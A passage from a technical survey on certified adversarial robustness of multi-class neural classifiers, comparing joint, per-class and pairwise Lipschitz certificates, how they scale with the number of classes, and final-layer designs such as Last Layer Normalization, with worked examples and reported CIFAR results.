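The per-class radius, by contrast, can exceed the joint radius by any factor, because L has to cover every class, even one that is nowhere near winning. Suppose we add a third score, 10x₁ − 1,000, to the classifier with scores x₁ and x₂. At x = (3, 0) the three scores are 3, 0 and −970. The third score's steep slope raises L from 1 to about 10, so the joint radius falls from 2.12 to 0.21. The per-class certificate compares that slope only with the third class's own margin of 973, so its radius stays at 1.5. The effect grows with the number of classes whose scores can move together, which the next section covers.

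A 1-Lipschitz network is guaranteed to have L = 1, usually with no separate information about each class. Dividing the margin by √2 then gives a valid radius, 41% larger than the one that follows from bounding every per-class constant by 1 and dividing by 2.

### A linear classifier with three classes

For a linear classifier with scores w_i · x, all the constants have simple formulas: L is the spectral norm of the matrix with rows w_i, L_i is the length of w_i, and L_ij is the length of w_i − w_j. Take

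w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0.8, 0.6).

Each row has length 1, so L_i + L_j = 2 for every pair. The spectral norm is √2, so √2 · L is also 2. The pairwise constants are smaller:

- L₁₂ = ‖(1, −1)‖ = 1.414
- L₁₃ = ‖(0.2, −0.6)‖ = 0.632
- L₂₃ = ‖(−0.8, 0.4)‖ = 0.894

At x = (3, 0) the scores are 3, 0 and 2.4, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.6 over class 3. The joint and per-class radii are both 0.6/2 = 0.30. The pairwise certificate gives 0.6/0.632 = 0.949 for class 3 and 3/1.414 = 2.12 for class 2, so its radius is the smaller of the two, 0.949. This is the true distance to the boundary, because classes 1 and 3 both score 2.7 at (2.7, 0.9), which is 0.949 from x.

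The pairwise radius is about three times as large because w₁ and w₃ point in similar directions. Most perturbations that raise one of these two scores also raise the other, so they hardly affect the gap. The per-class certificate allows for a perturbation that lowers one score and raises the other, both at their full rates. For rows of length 1 at an angle θ, the pairwise constant is 2 · sin(θ/2), which equals the per-class sum of 2 only if the rows point in opposite directions. In an image classifier, the strongest rival is often a similar-looking class whose score depends on many of the same features, and the pairwise form can increase the radius most in such cases.

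At x = (1, −2) the scores are 1, −2 and −0.4. Class 3 is again the runner-up, with a margin of 1.4, and its boundary with class 1 is 1.4/0.632 = 2.21 away. Class 2 trails class 1 by 3, but their boundary is only 3/1.414 = 2.12 away, because the gap between them can close more than twice as fast. Checking only the runner-up would therefore give a radius of 2.21, and that certificate would be false because classes 1 and 2 tie at (−0.5, −0.5), which is within that radius.

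| Input | Runner-up | Joint radius | Per-class radius | Pairwise radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | class 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| (1, −2) | class 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) points out that the pairwise radius is exact for every linear classifier. This assumes that the attacker can move the input anywhere. If all values must stay between 0 and 1, as in an image, the nearest tie may lie outside the permitted range, and the true distance is then larger than the certificate.

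Jordan and Dimakis propose a compromise that needs only one constant for all pairs. They measure changes in the score vector with what they call the cross-norm, which is the largest change in any single score or in any difference between two scores. The Lipschitz constant in this norm is at least as large as every L_ij, so the margin divided by it is a certified radius, with no factor of √2. This constant is also never larger than √2 · L. In the example it is 1.414, the largest of the pairwise constants, and the radius at (3, 0) is 0.42. That is better than 0.30, but less than half the radius that the separate pairwise constants give.

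### Pairwise constants from the final layer

A deep network ends in a linear layer, so much of this example carries over. If T(x) is the output of the trunk and w_i the final layer's row for class i, then

F_c(x) − F_j(x) = (w_c − w_j) · T(x) + a constant.

The trunk's output moves by at most L_trunk · r, so the difference between the scores moves by at most L_trunk · ‖w_c − w_j‖ · r. This gives the certified radius

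minimum over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_trunk · ‖w_c − w_j‖).

This is Proposition 2 of Tsuzuku and colleagues, who offer it as an alternative to Proposition 1 and use it for all the certificates they report. It adds little computation because L_trunk, the slowest part to compute, is the same for all pairs, and the distances between the rows can be computed in advance.

If the joint constant also comes from multiplying layer bounds, it is L_trunk · ‖W‖, where W is the final layer's weight matrix, with rows w_j. Since ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 · ‖W‖, the radius from Proposition 2 is then at least as large as the one from Proposition 1. Suppose a trunk with constant 1 maps an image to (3, 0), and the final layer has the three rows of the linear example. Proposition 1 certifies a radius of 0.30, and Proposition 2 certifies 0.949 for the same prediction.

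Unlike in the linear case, 0.949 is only a lower bound here. The formula assumes that some perturbation moves the trunk's output at the maximum rate, L_trunk, in exactly the direction w_j − w_c. The trunk may respond much more weakly in that direction than in others, but L_trunk is a single bound for all directions. A method that directly bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole function F_c − F_j can account for this difference. Fazlyab and colleagues designed LipLT for such score differences, and they use the resulting pairwise radius in training.

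The row-difference formula shows how the final layer affects the guarantee. If two rows nearly coincide, the constant is small, but so is the margin, because the margin is the inner product of w_c − w_j with the trunk's output. Designers can also control the lengths of the rows, and a later section covers normalized final layers.

### Adding the same function to every score

Adding the same function g(x) to all K scores leaves every difference F_i − F_j unchanged, so the predicted class, the margins, the true distance to the decision boundary and the pairwise constants all stay the same. But g can make the joint and per-class constants arbitrarily large, because they measure how fast the scores themselves change.

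In the linear example, let g(x) = 10x₁. The rows become (11, 0), (10, 1) and (10.8, 0.6), and the scores at (3, 0) become 33, 30 and 32.4. The margin is still 0.6, and the pairwise radius is still 0.949. The per-class radius falls from 0.30 to 0.028, and the joint radius falls to 0.023.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on differences between scores, so it has the same value whatever g is. Hein and Andriushchenko point this out and designed their cross-Lipschitz penalty, described in a later section, to be unaffected by g too. They contrast it with earlier work that forced the network's global constant to be smaller than 1. Such a limit also restricts changes that all the scores share, even though these cannot affect a prediction.

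Choosing g suitably can also reduce the constants. Subtracting the average of the K scores from each score never increases the joint constant, because it removes only changes that all the scores share. In the original example, it raises the joint radius at (3, 0) from 0.30 to 0.42 and the per-class radius from 0.30 to 0.68. It may not help with per-class constants, however, because if two scores are flat and a third is steep, subtracting the average makes the flat ones steeper.

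For a single pair, the best choice is to subtract the rival's score F_j from every score. Class j then has a constant score of 0, class c has the score F_c − F_j, and their per-class constants sum to exactly L_cj. The pairwise certificate in effect does this separately for each rival. The cross-norm of Jordan and Dimakis still depends on g, because it also includes the changes in single scores. Without them, it would not strictly be a norm, since a nonzero vector with K equal entries would have length zero. For a certificate, the largest difference between the changes in two scores would be enough, and g would then have no effect.

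### A certificate from local pairwise constants

All the constants so far are global, so a steep slope anywhere reduces the certified radius at every input. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that global constants are poorly suited to good classifiers. Ideally, a classifier's scores would be almost flat over large regions and change sharply between them, and a global constant reflects only the sharp changes.

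Their theorem therefore uses a local pairwise constant. For an input x and a distance R, let L_cj(x, R) be the largest length of the gradient of F_c − F_j, measured in the dual norm, at any point within R of x. Then

min { R, minimum over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj(x, R) }

is a certified radius for every R, and one can choose the R that makes it largest. The proof has three steps:

1. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the total change in F_c − F_j is the integral of its gradient multiplied by δ.
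2. If δ is no longer than R, the whole line lies within R of x, so this change is at most L_cj(x, R) · ‖δ‖.
3. For class j to catch up, the change has to equal at least the margin, so ‖δ‖ must be at least the margin divided by L_cj(x, R).

A local bound certifies nothing outside its region, so a larger R allows a larger certificate, but it can also increase the local Lipschitz constant. Suppose there is one rival class, the margin is 2, and the local constant is 1 + R, up to a global maximum of 8. The certified radius is the smaller of R and 2 divided by the local constant. This gives 0.5 for R = 0.5 and 2/3 for R = 2. The best choice is R = 1, which gives a radius of 1. The global constant gives 2/8 = 0.25.

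The theorem requires scores with continuous gradients, which excludes ReLU networks because their gradients can jump. Jordan and Dimakis prove a corresponding certificate for ReLU networks. It uses the largest ratio of output change to input change in a region around x, so it needs no gradients.

### What locality gained in experiments

To apply their theorem, Hein and Andriushchenko needed a proven bound on L_cj(x, R). They derived one for networks with a single hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU, whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Moving the network's input by at most R changes a hidden unit's input by at most R times the length of that unit's weight vector. This limits the unit's slope to a known range, and combining these ranges over all pairs of hidden units bounds the gradient of F_c − F_j. The technique also works for deeper networks in principle, but it has to follow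 almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows rapidly.

They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and calculated two radii for each test image, one from the local constant and one from the global pairwise constant ‖w_c − w_j‖ · ‖U‖, where U is the hidden layer's weight matrix. The table shows the average ratio of the global radius to the local one for four kinds of training: no regularization, dropout (randomly switching off units), weight decay (penalizing large weights) and the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

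| Dataset | None | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The global radius was always smaller than the local one. The lowest ratio of global to local radius was 0.13, which makes the local radius nearly eight times as large, while on MNIST without regularization it was only about 1.4 times as large. Both radii use pairwise constants, so the experiment does not measure the advantage of pairwise constants over joint or per-class ones. The gain may not come entirely from locality, because the local bound also takes into account how the weights of the two layers combine, whereas the global constant is a product of two norms.

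A local pairwise certificate can still be very loose if the bound on the Lipschitz constant is poor. Hein and Andriushchenko also tested kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. On MNIST, the average guaranteed radius was between 0.037 and 0.058, depending on the regularization, but the perturbations that changed the prediction averaged 1.91 to 3.12 in length. They attribute much of this gap to their bound, which takes the worst case of each term in a long sum separately.

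*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) reports that on a deeper network, an MNIST network with three hidden layers, the global constant gave a radius 53% smaller than the local one. For much larger networks, proven local bounds are hard to obtain. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the global product bound can be arbitrarily loose for standard networks such as ResNet-110. It instead estimates the local constant by searching for steep points within 0.15 of the input, but this estimate does not provide a certificate.

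### Whether global constants are good enough

From their results on one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues used global constants to certify a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. That radius is small, but they could not obtain comparable certificates when they trained the same architecture with other methods. Their training procedure penalizes a large Lipschitz bound, which can leave little difference between the global and local constants. In a smaller network trained this way, they estimated the true global constant at only 1.02 times the local one.

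A theoretical result also helps explain why training can make up for the coarseness of a global constant. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which describes the GloRo method, proves that if a two-class classifier has local certificates of radius ε on some set of points, another classifier makes the same predictions on those points and has global certificates of radius ε there. One such classifier uses as its score half the distance to the nearest point of the negative class minus half the distance to the nearest point of the positive class. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Certified balls around points of different classes cannot overlap, so those points are at least 2ε apart, and the score therefore has an absolute value of at least ε at every point in the set.

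The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, not that a given architecture can represent it, that training will find it, or that it will classify new inputs well. Architecture matters even for local certificates. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that some decision boundaries of piecewise-linear networks, which include all ReLU networks, never allow tight certificates, whatever weights produce them. Even with exact local constants, some points will have a certified radius smaller than their true distance from the boundary.

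## How the bound changes with the number of classes

The number of classes, K, does not appear in any of the three certificates, but the Lipschitz constants they use can depend on it. If each of the K scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the per-class radius is half the margin for every K, while the joint radius may shrink in proportion to 1/√K. With 1,000 classes, the joint radius can be about 22 times smaller than the per-class radius for the same prediction.

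### Where the √K comes from

A perturbation of length t moves each score by at most t, so the change in the whole score vector has a length of at most

√(t² + t² + … + t²) = √K · t.

For two functions with constants L_1 and L_2, Tsuzuku and colleagues give the constant of the stacked function as √(L_1² + L_2²). Applying this rule repeatedly to K scores bounds the joint constant by √(L_1² + … + L_K²), which is √K if every constant is 1.

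The joint certificate divides the margin by √2 · L, which is now √(2K). The per-class certificate divides it by 1 + 1 = 2. For a margin of 1, the radii are:

| K | Joint radius | Per-class radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.5 |

The joint radius is smaller because combining the per-class constants discards the limit on each individual score. The factor √K allows for all K scores moving by t at once, which is a total change of length √K · t. The joint certificate uses only this length, so it must cover the case where the whole change falls on the two scores being compared. Each of them could then move by √(K/2) · t, or about 22t for 1,000 classes, although a per-class constant of 1 limits each to t.

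Even though the joint constant may be √K, robustness does not fall by that factor. If every per-class constant is 1, the distance to the decision boundary is at least half the margin for any K, so a radius of margin/√(2K) is smaller than necessary whenever K is greater than 2. When the per-class constants are known, it is better to use them directly. Dividing every score by √K does not help, because it reduces the joint constant to at most 1 but also divides the margin by √K.

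This problem does not arise in a 1-Lipschitz network with K outputs, where the joint certificate gives margin/√2 for any K.

### The effect of the output norm

The √K comes from measuring the change in the scores by its Euclidean length. One can keep ℓ2 for the perturbation and use another norm, ℓr, for the score vector. K changes of size t then have a combined length of K^(1/r) · t. By the same dual-norm argument that gave the factor √2, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2^(1−1/r) times the ℓr length of the change. The certificate therefore divides the margin by

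2^(1−1/r) · K^(1/r).

For r = 2 this is √(2K) again. Other norms give very different denominators:

| Output norm | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ℓ2 | 4.47 | 14.1 | 44.7 |
| ℓ4 | 2.99 | 5.32 | 9.46 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single score, so the joint constant in this norm is the largest per-class constant. Adding more scores with constant 1 does not increase it. The ℓ∞ certificate is therefore the per-class certificate with every L_i replaced by the largest one, which makes it weaker if some classes have much steeper scores than others.

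The ℓ∞ norm is not the best choice for every network. If a network is 1-Lipschitz with ℓ2 as its output norm, switching to ℓ∞ raises the denominator of the certified radius from √2 to 2. The ℓ2 norm gives a loose bound only when its constant comes from combining separate bounds for each class.

### When the joint constant really is √K

Suppose the score of each class i is x₁ + b_i, where b_i is a fixed number. All K scores change by the same amount when x₁ changes, so the joint Lipschitz constant is exactly √K. The differences between the scores never change, so no perturbation can alter the prediction, but the joint certificate gives a radius of only margin/√(2K).

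Subtracting the mean score solves the problem here: the joint constant falls from √K to 0, and the certified radius becomes infinite.

Subtracting the mean score doesn't always help. Suppose half the scores are x₁ + b_i and the other half are −x₁ + b_i. The slopes already average to zero, so subtracting the mean leaves the joint constant at √K. The pairwise constants are 0 within each half and 2 between the halves, so every prediction has a robust radius of at least half its margin. The radius certified by the joint bound is again too small by a factor of at least √(K/2).

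In both examples the scores depend on only one input coordinate. More generally, consider a trunk that outputs m numbers and a final layer whose K rows each have Euclidean norm 1. The squared singular values of the final layer's weight matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which is K. At most m of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least K/m, and the spectral norm is at least √(K/m). With 1,000 classes and a trunk output of 100 numbers, the spectral norm is at least 3.16. The joint certificate then divides the margin by at least 4.47 times the trunk's constant, while the pairwise certificate divides it by at most twice the trunk's constant.

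If m is at least K − 1, the joint certificate need not lose anything. The K rows can then form a regular simplex, an arrangement in which all rows have length 1 and all distances between them are equal. For K = 3 this is an equilateral triangle centred at the origin, and for K = 4 a regular tetrahedron. The constants follow in three steps:

1. The rows add up to zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with any one row gives 1 + (K − 1)a = 0, where a is the inner product of two different rows, so a = −1/(K − 1).
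2. The squared distance between two rows is 2 − 2a = 2K/(K − 1).
3. The matrix WWᵀ has 1 on its diagonal and a everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 − a = K/(K − 1), so the spectral norm of W is √(K/(K − 1)).

Multiplying this spectral norm by √2 gives √(2K/(K − 1)), which is the distance between any two rows. The joint and pairwise certificates therefore agree for every pair of classes, and for a linear classifier both give the true distance to the boundary. Their denominator falls as K grows, from 2 for two classes to 1.73 for three, 1.49 for ten and 1.415 for 1,000. The per-class certificate always divides by 2, so with many classes its radius is about 29% smaller than the joint certificate's.

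The effect of K on the joint certificate therefore depends on how the scores change relative to one another. The joint constant grows with √K if all the scores depend on a few shared directions, but not if each class has its own direction, as in the simplex.

### Whether more classes must reduce the certified radius

For any decision boundary, some set of scores makes the pairwise certificate exact, however many classes there are. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* proves this by constructing the scores. Take any classifier and let d(x) be the distance from x to its decision boundary. Give the predicted class a score of d(x) and every other class a score of 0. This leaves the predictions unchanged, and every pairwise constant is at most 1. To see why, compare two inputs x and x′:

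- If both have the same label, the difference between two scores changes by at most |d(x) − d(x′)|. This is at most ‖x − x′‖, because moving an input by some distance cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than that.
- If they have different labels, the difference changes by at most d(x) + d(x′). The straight line from x to x′ crosses the boundary at some point a. Since d(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ and d(x′) ≤ ‖x′ − a‖, the sum is at most ‖x − x′‖.

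The margin at x is d(x) − 0, so the pairwise radius is d(x), the largest radius any certificate could give. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with class 1 below 0, class 2 between 0 and 4, and class 3 above 4. At x = 1 the scores are 0, 1 and 0, and the certified radius is 1. Adding 997 more classes above 10 adds 997 zeros to the scores at x = 1, and the certified radius is still 1.

The other two certificates also work well with these scores. Each score has a constant of at most 1, so the per-class radius is at least half the true distance. The joint constant is also at most 1, because the score vectors of two inputs with different labels are √(d(x)² + d(x′)²) apart, which is less than d(x) + d(x′). The joint certificate therefore gives at least 71% of the true distance for any K.

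This theorem covers every point and any number of classes, whereas the one in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* covers only two classes and a chosen set of certified points. The new theorem also implies that if examples with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, some classifier labels every example correctly and certifies every example at radius ε.

More classes can still reduce the true distance to the nearest boundary. Splitting the class "dog" into 100 breeds adds boundaries between the breeds and removes none, so a picture of a dog may lie much closer to one. The theorem shows only that certification adds no further loss.

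A real network also has to represent these scores, at least approximately. The approximation results that Brau and colleagues discuss cover only functions with a single output, not vectors of K scores. But each score in the construction is a 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, so K separate networks could approximate one score each. The per-class certificate would then give nearly half the true distance.

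Corners in the decision boundary can also make the certified radius smaller than the distance to the boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts one class where the larger of x₁ and x₂ is positive and the other class elsewhere. The score max(x₁, x₂) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and gives a certified radius of 0.4 at (0.4, 0.4), but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is 0.57 away. The points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc, which a piecewise-linear score can only approximate with straight segments.

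The loss grows with the number of dimensions in which the corner forms. In a cube with side ε just opposite the corner, this kind of score certifies no point at radius ε. In two dimensions, about 79% of the cube is within ε of the boundary, so the certificate wrongly rejects the other 21%. In ten dimensions, it wrongly rejects 99.75%.

Larger networks can reduce this loss by rounding off the scores near a corner. In an experiment with two-dimensional data around one right-angled corner, a hidden layer of two units was enough to represent a boundary at least ε from every example, but certifying nearly all the examples took 200 units. It is hard to predict from this toy example how large an image classifier would need to be. The effect comes from the shape of the boundary rather than K. It occurs even with two classes, but not in a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, because the pairwise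 radius of a linear classifier is always exact.

### How the number of classes affects learning

Even if suitable scores exist, a network has to learn them from a limited number of examples. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the error on new inputs, based on performance on the training examples, and it holds with high probability. Many such bounds increase with the number of classes, K. They are relevant to whether a classifier with large certified radii on its training examples will also classify new inputs correctly. They do not affect the validity of a certificate, which holds for a given input however the network was trained.

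Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors*, study a classifier that gives each class a score of minus the distance to its nearest training example. Each of these scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They define the margin as half the difference between two scores, which here equals the per-class certified radius. Their bound can therefore be read in terms of certified radii. The error on new inputs is at most the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong or that have a radius below γ, plus a term of order

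min { (1/γ) · (log K / n)^(1/(D+1)), γ^(−D/2) · (log K / n)^(1/2) }

and smaller terms that do not depend on K. Here n is the number of training examples, and the inputs are scaled so that no two are more than 1 apart. D is the doubling dimension: any ball of inputs can be covered by 2^D balls of half the radius.

K appears only inside a logarithm because each input has only one predicted class. The proof covers the input space with N small balls and counts the possible classifiers, up to a small error. At the centre of each ball, it records only the predicted class and its margin. With 4/ε possible margin values, this gives about 4K/ε combinations per ball and (4K/ε)^N in total. The logarithm of this total is N · log(4K/ε). Recording all K scores separately would give a logarithm proportional to K. A class and a distance also fully describe the distance-based scores in the completeness theorem.

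Earlier bounds of this type grew with √K or faster. To keep the main term of the new bound constant, n has to grow in proportion to log K, so raising K from 10 to 1,000 takes about three times as many examples. With a bound proportional to √(K/n), it takes 100 times as many.

Kontorovich and Weiss also prove a bound that does not depend on K and holds even for infinitely many classes. The expected error of the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier is at most twice the lowest possible error plus 4L/n^(1/(D+1)), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the true class probabilities, with changes measured in ℓ∞. L is unknown in practice, so the bound cannot be calculated from the data. It is an open question whether a margin bound can also avoid K entirely.

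These results are of little use for estimating the actual error of an image classifier, because the number of examples needed to halve the first term grows exponentially with D. If D is 20, halving it takes 2²¹, or about two million, times as many examples. Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017) note in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* that the margin bound applies only to Kontorovich and Weiss's nearest-neighbour method and not to more common classifiers.

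Lei and colleagues obtain a logarithmic dependence on the number of classes K for two of these common methods, multinomial logistic regression and a multi-class support vector machine. The first trains linear scores with cross-entropy, and the second trains them to have large margins. The best earlier bounds for both grew with √K.

Part of the improvement comes from the choice of norm, as with the certificates. Some loss functions have a moderate Lipschitz constant when score changes are measured in ℓ∞, and converting this constant to ℓ2 multiplies it by √K. Lei and colleagues avoid this factor by working with ℓ∞ directly.

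They also explain why many older bounds grow at least linearly with K. These bounds calculate a complexity for each class separately and add the results. But training often limits the combined length of all the weight vectors, say to 1, so if one class has a long weight vector, the others must have short ones. Treating the classes separately ignores this shared limit and lets every weight vector have length 1 at once, for a combined length of √K.

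A similar sum appears in *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), which defines a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For two classes, the paper proves a generalization bound that improves as stability increases. The bound assumes that the inputs are distributed so that a Lipschitz function of them is rarely far from its average. It implies that a classifier can fit noisy training data almost perfectly and also be very stable only if it has on the order of n · d parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions.

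To extend this to K classes, von Berg and colleagues split the problem into K two-class problems, each separating one class from the rest, and add up their complexities. This multiplies the bound by K. The main term shrinks as 1/√n, so keeping it constant as K rises from 10 to 1,000 would take 10,000 times as many examples.

There are good reasons to doubt that this factor of K reflects a real effect of having more classes. It comes from an upper bound that adds up the classes separately and ignores how they constrain one another, much like the older bounds that Lei and colleagues criticise. It also has an odd consequence for network size. In the sharper version of the two-class bound, the required number of parameters grows with the square of the stability, so an extra factor of K divides the minimum number that can be proven necessary by K². For the same stability, the proven minimum for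 ten classes would be only a hundredth of that for two, apart from constants. This is more plausibly a weakness of the proof than a sign that problems with more classes need smaller networks.

Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that wider networks were more stable. Both datasets have ten classes, so these experiments do not show how stability changes with the number of classes, K.

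## Designing the final layer when there are many classes

The simplest way to make a whole network 1-Lipschitz is to constrain the final layer in the same way as the layers below it. Its weight matrix W then has K mutually perpendicular rows of length 1 and a spectral norm of 1, so margin/√2 is a certified radius for any number of classes. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argued in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that this design, which was the usual one at the time, makes learning harder when there are many classes.

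### Why perpendicular rows restrict learning

To raise one class's score on an image, a training step has to turn that class's row towards the trunk's output for the image, because the row cannot become longer. The other K − 1 rows (9 with ten classes, 99 with a hundred) then have to turn as well to stay perpendicular to it. Singla and colleagues conclude that learning about one class makes the layer forget something about the others.

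Requiring the rows to be perpendicular restricts the layer more as the number of classes, K, grows. If the trunk has m outputs, K rows of length 1 have K(m − 1) free parameters. Perpendicularity adds one condition for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of rows, which removes a share of (K − 1)/(2(m − 1)) of those parameters. LipConvnet, the convolutional network used in these experiments, has m = 1,024, so the share is 0.4% for 10 classes, 4.8% for 100 and 49% for 1,000.

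A loss of 4.8% seems too small to matter much, but perpendicular rows also put all classes equally far apart. For example, CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes, includes both maple and oak trees. If their rows are perpendicular, a trunk output of length 1 that favours both equally gives each a score of at most 0.71. If the rows are 30° apart, each score can reach 0.97, so both trees can lead a class whose row is perpendicular to theirs by more.

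### When there are more classes than trunk outputs

An m-dimensional space can contain at most m mutually perpendicular rows, so the design is impossible if K is greater than m. Limiting the spectral norm to 1 is still possible, but it makes the rows short. As noted in the previous section, the squared row lengths and the squared singular values have the same sum. At most m singular values are nonzero, and the limit keeps each of them at or below 1, so the average squared row length is at most m/K.

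With 1,000 classes and 100 trunk outputs, the average squared row length is at most 0.1, which corresponds to a row length of about 0.32. Short rows give small margins, and the joint certificate still divides those margins by √2.

For example, a final layer with four classes and two trunk outputs can have rows that point up, down, left and right. Its spectral norm is 1 if each row has length 0.71. At the trunk output (1, 0), the best score is 0.71 and the runner-up's is 0, so the joint radius is 0.5, but the nearest tie is 0.71 away. The pairwise certificate gives exactly this distance, because neighbouring rows are only 1 apart. Short rows therefore don't reduce the certified radius if the certificate uses the distances between rows.

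### Last Layer Normalization

Singla and colleagues dropped the perpendicularity requirement and kept only the unit length. They call the method Last Layer Normalization, and it works as follows:

1. Keep the trunk, with output T(x), 1-Lipschitz.
2. Store an unconstrained vector v_i for each class and divide it by its length to get the row w_i. Each row can now turn without affecting the others.
3. Compute the scores F_i(x) = w_i · T(x) + b_i, where b_i is a learned constant.
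4. Certify with the row-difference formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues, using a trunk constant of 1.

The old formula for the radius, margin/√2, is no longer valid because two rows of length 1 can be up to 2 apart. If the trunk outputs a single number t and the two scores are t and −t, the margin at t = 0.5 is 1. The old formula would certify a radius of 0.71, but the scores tie at t = 0, which is 0.5 away.

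Singla and colleagues also tried leaving the row lengths unconstrained. Training then often produced long rows, which increased the distances between them and led to smaller radii. Length alone cannot fully explain the smaller radii, since lengthening all rows by the same factor increases the margins as much as the distances. The scale of the scores also affects training, as explained below.

### Results on 10 and 100 classes

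Singla and colleagues trained eight LipConvnets of different depths with and without Last Layer Normalization. All used orthogonal convolutions and MaxMin, which is GroupSort with groups of two. The table shows certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255, in percent. Each network has one more convolutional layer than the number in its name.

| Network | CIFAR-10 without | CIFAR-10 with | CIFAR-100 without | CIFAR-100 with |
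|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 59.18 | 59.58 | 27.86 | 31.93 |
| LipConvnet-10 | 60.86 | 61.08 | 29.39 | 33.32 |
| LipConvnet-15 | 61.36 | 61.94 | 28.81 | 33.52 |
| LipConvnet-20 | 61.87 | 61.44 | 29.34 | 33.48 |
| LipConvnet-25 | 60.17 | 61.21 | 28.59 | 32.87 |
| LipConvnet-30 | 59.06 | 58.97 | 28.74 | 32.82 |
| LipConvnet-35 | 58.50 | 59.05 | 28.34 | 32.10 |
| LipConvnet-40 | 54.39 | 58.27 | 28.00 | 29.71 |

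On CIFAR-100 every network improved, seven of them by about 4 to 5 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy rose too, from 42.92% to 47.72% for LipConvnet-15. On CIFAR-10 most changes were small, and two were negative. Perpendicular rows are all √2 apart, so both certificates give the same radius. The gains therefore cannot come from the new certificate alone, and the networks must have learned better scores.

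LipConvnet-40 does not fit the pattern, since it gained more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, possibly because of variation between training runs. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) reports only 55.74% on CIFAR-10 for a similar LipConvnet-40 with Last Layer Normalization. The results fit the argument about perpendicular rows, but they do not isolate the effect of K, because CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10 (500 compared with 5,000).

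Singla and Feizi made Last Layer Normalization their baseline. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) indicate in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* that CPL and SLL, two 85-layer networks with 1-Lipschitz layers, also used it. On CIFAR-100, these networks' largest pairwise constants were 1.6 and 1.5, more than perpendicular rows allow. On CIFAR-10, both were √2, so those versions may have used the older design.

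### A final layer with a hidden layer

Singla and Feizi went further and replaced the linear final layer with a small network, or head, with one hidden layer, which can represent more complicated boundaries between classes. The head does not have to be 1-Lipschitz, and certifying it is enough to certify the whole network. The trunk's output T(x) cannot move further than the input x does, so if the head's prediction stays the same within a distance R of T(x), the whole network's prediction stays the same within R of x.

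The certificate is based on curvature, the rate at which a function's slope changes. Let g be the head's score for the predicted class minus its score for one rival, and let y₀ = T(x). The goal is a lower bound on the distance from y₀ to the nearest point y where the two scores tie, g(y) = 0.

1. Choose a number η and find the minimum of ½‖y − y₀‖² + η · g(y) over all y. At a tie the second term is zero, so the minimum is at most half the squared distance to the nearest tie.
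2. If the minimum is positive, the square root of twice its value is a certified radius. Choose η to make this radius as large as possible.
3. To find the minimum reliably, keep the function convex, meaning bowl-shaped. The first term curves upwards at a rate of 1 in every direction. If the curvature of g is never more than κ in absolute value, the sum is convex for every η between −1/κ and 1/κ.

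If the minimum lies at a tie, the radius is exact for the head. Suppose the head has a single input, y₀ = 0 and g(y) = 3 − y − y²/2. The slope of g is unbounded, so g has no global Lipschitz constant. But the curvature of g has absolute value 1 everywhere, and η = 0.62 gives a radius of 1.65, the exact distance to the nearest tie.

The head uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because ReLU's curvature is not finite at zero. Ordinary training gave high accuracy but very small certified radii. Singla and Feizi therefore trained the head on adversarial perturbations of the trunk's output and penalized the head's curvature.

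On CIFAR-100, certified robust accuracy at 36/255 rose from 32.08% to 39.27% for LipConvnet-25 and from 28.53% to 38.69% for LipConvnet-40. On CIFAR-10, the gains ranged from 3.1 to 9.8 percentage points. The new networks also had different pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values to shrink the image. On CIFAR-100, the new pooling alone changed the result by between −1.7 and +1.1 points, so it explains little of the gain. The effect of the adversarial training is harder to separate because the baseline with a linear final layer did not use it.

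### The ninety classes that the certificate skipped

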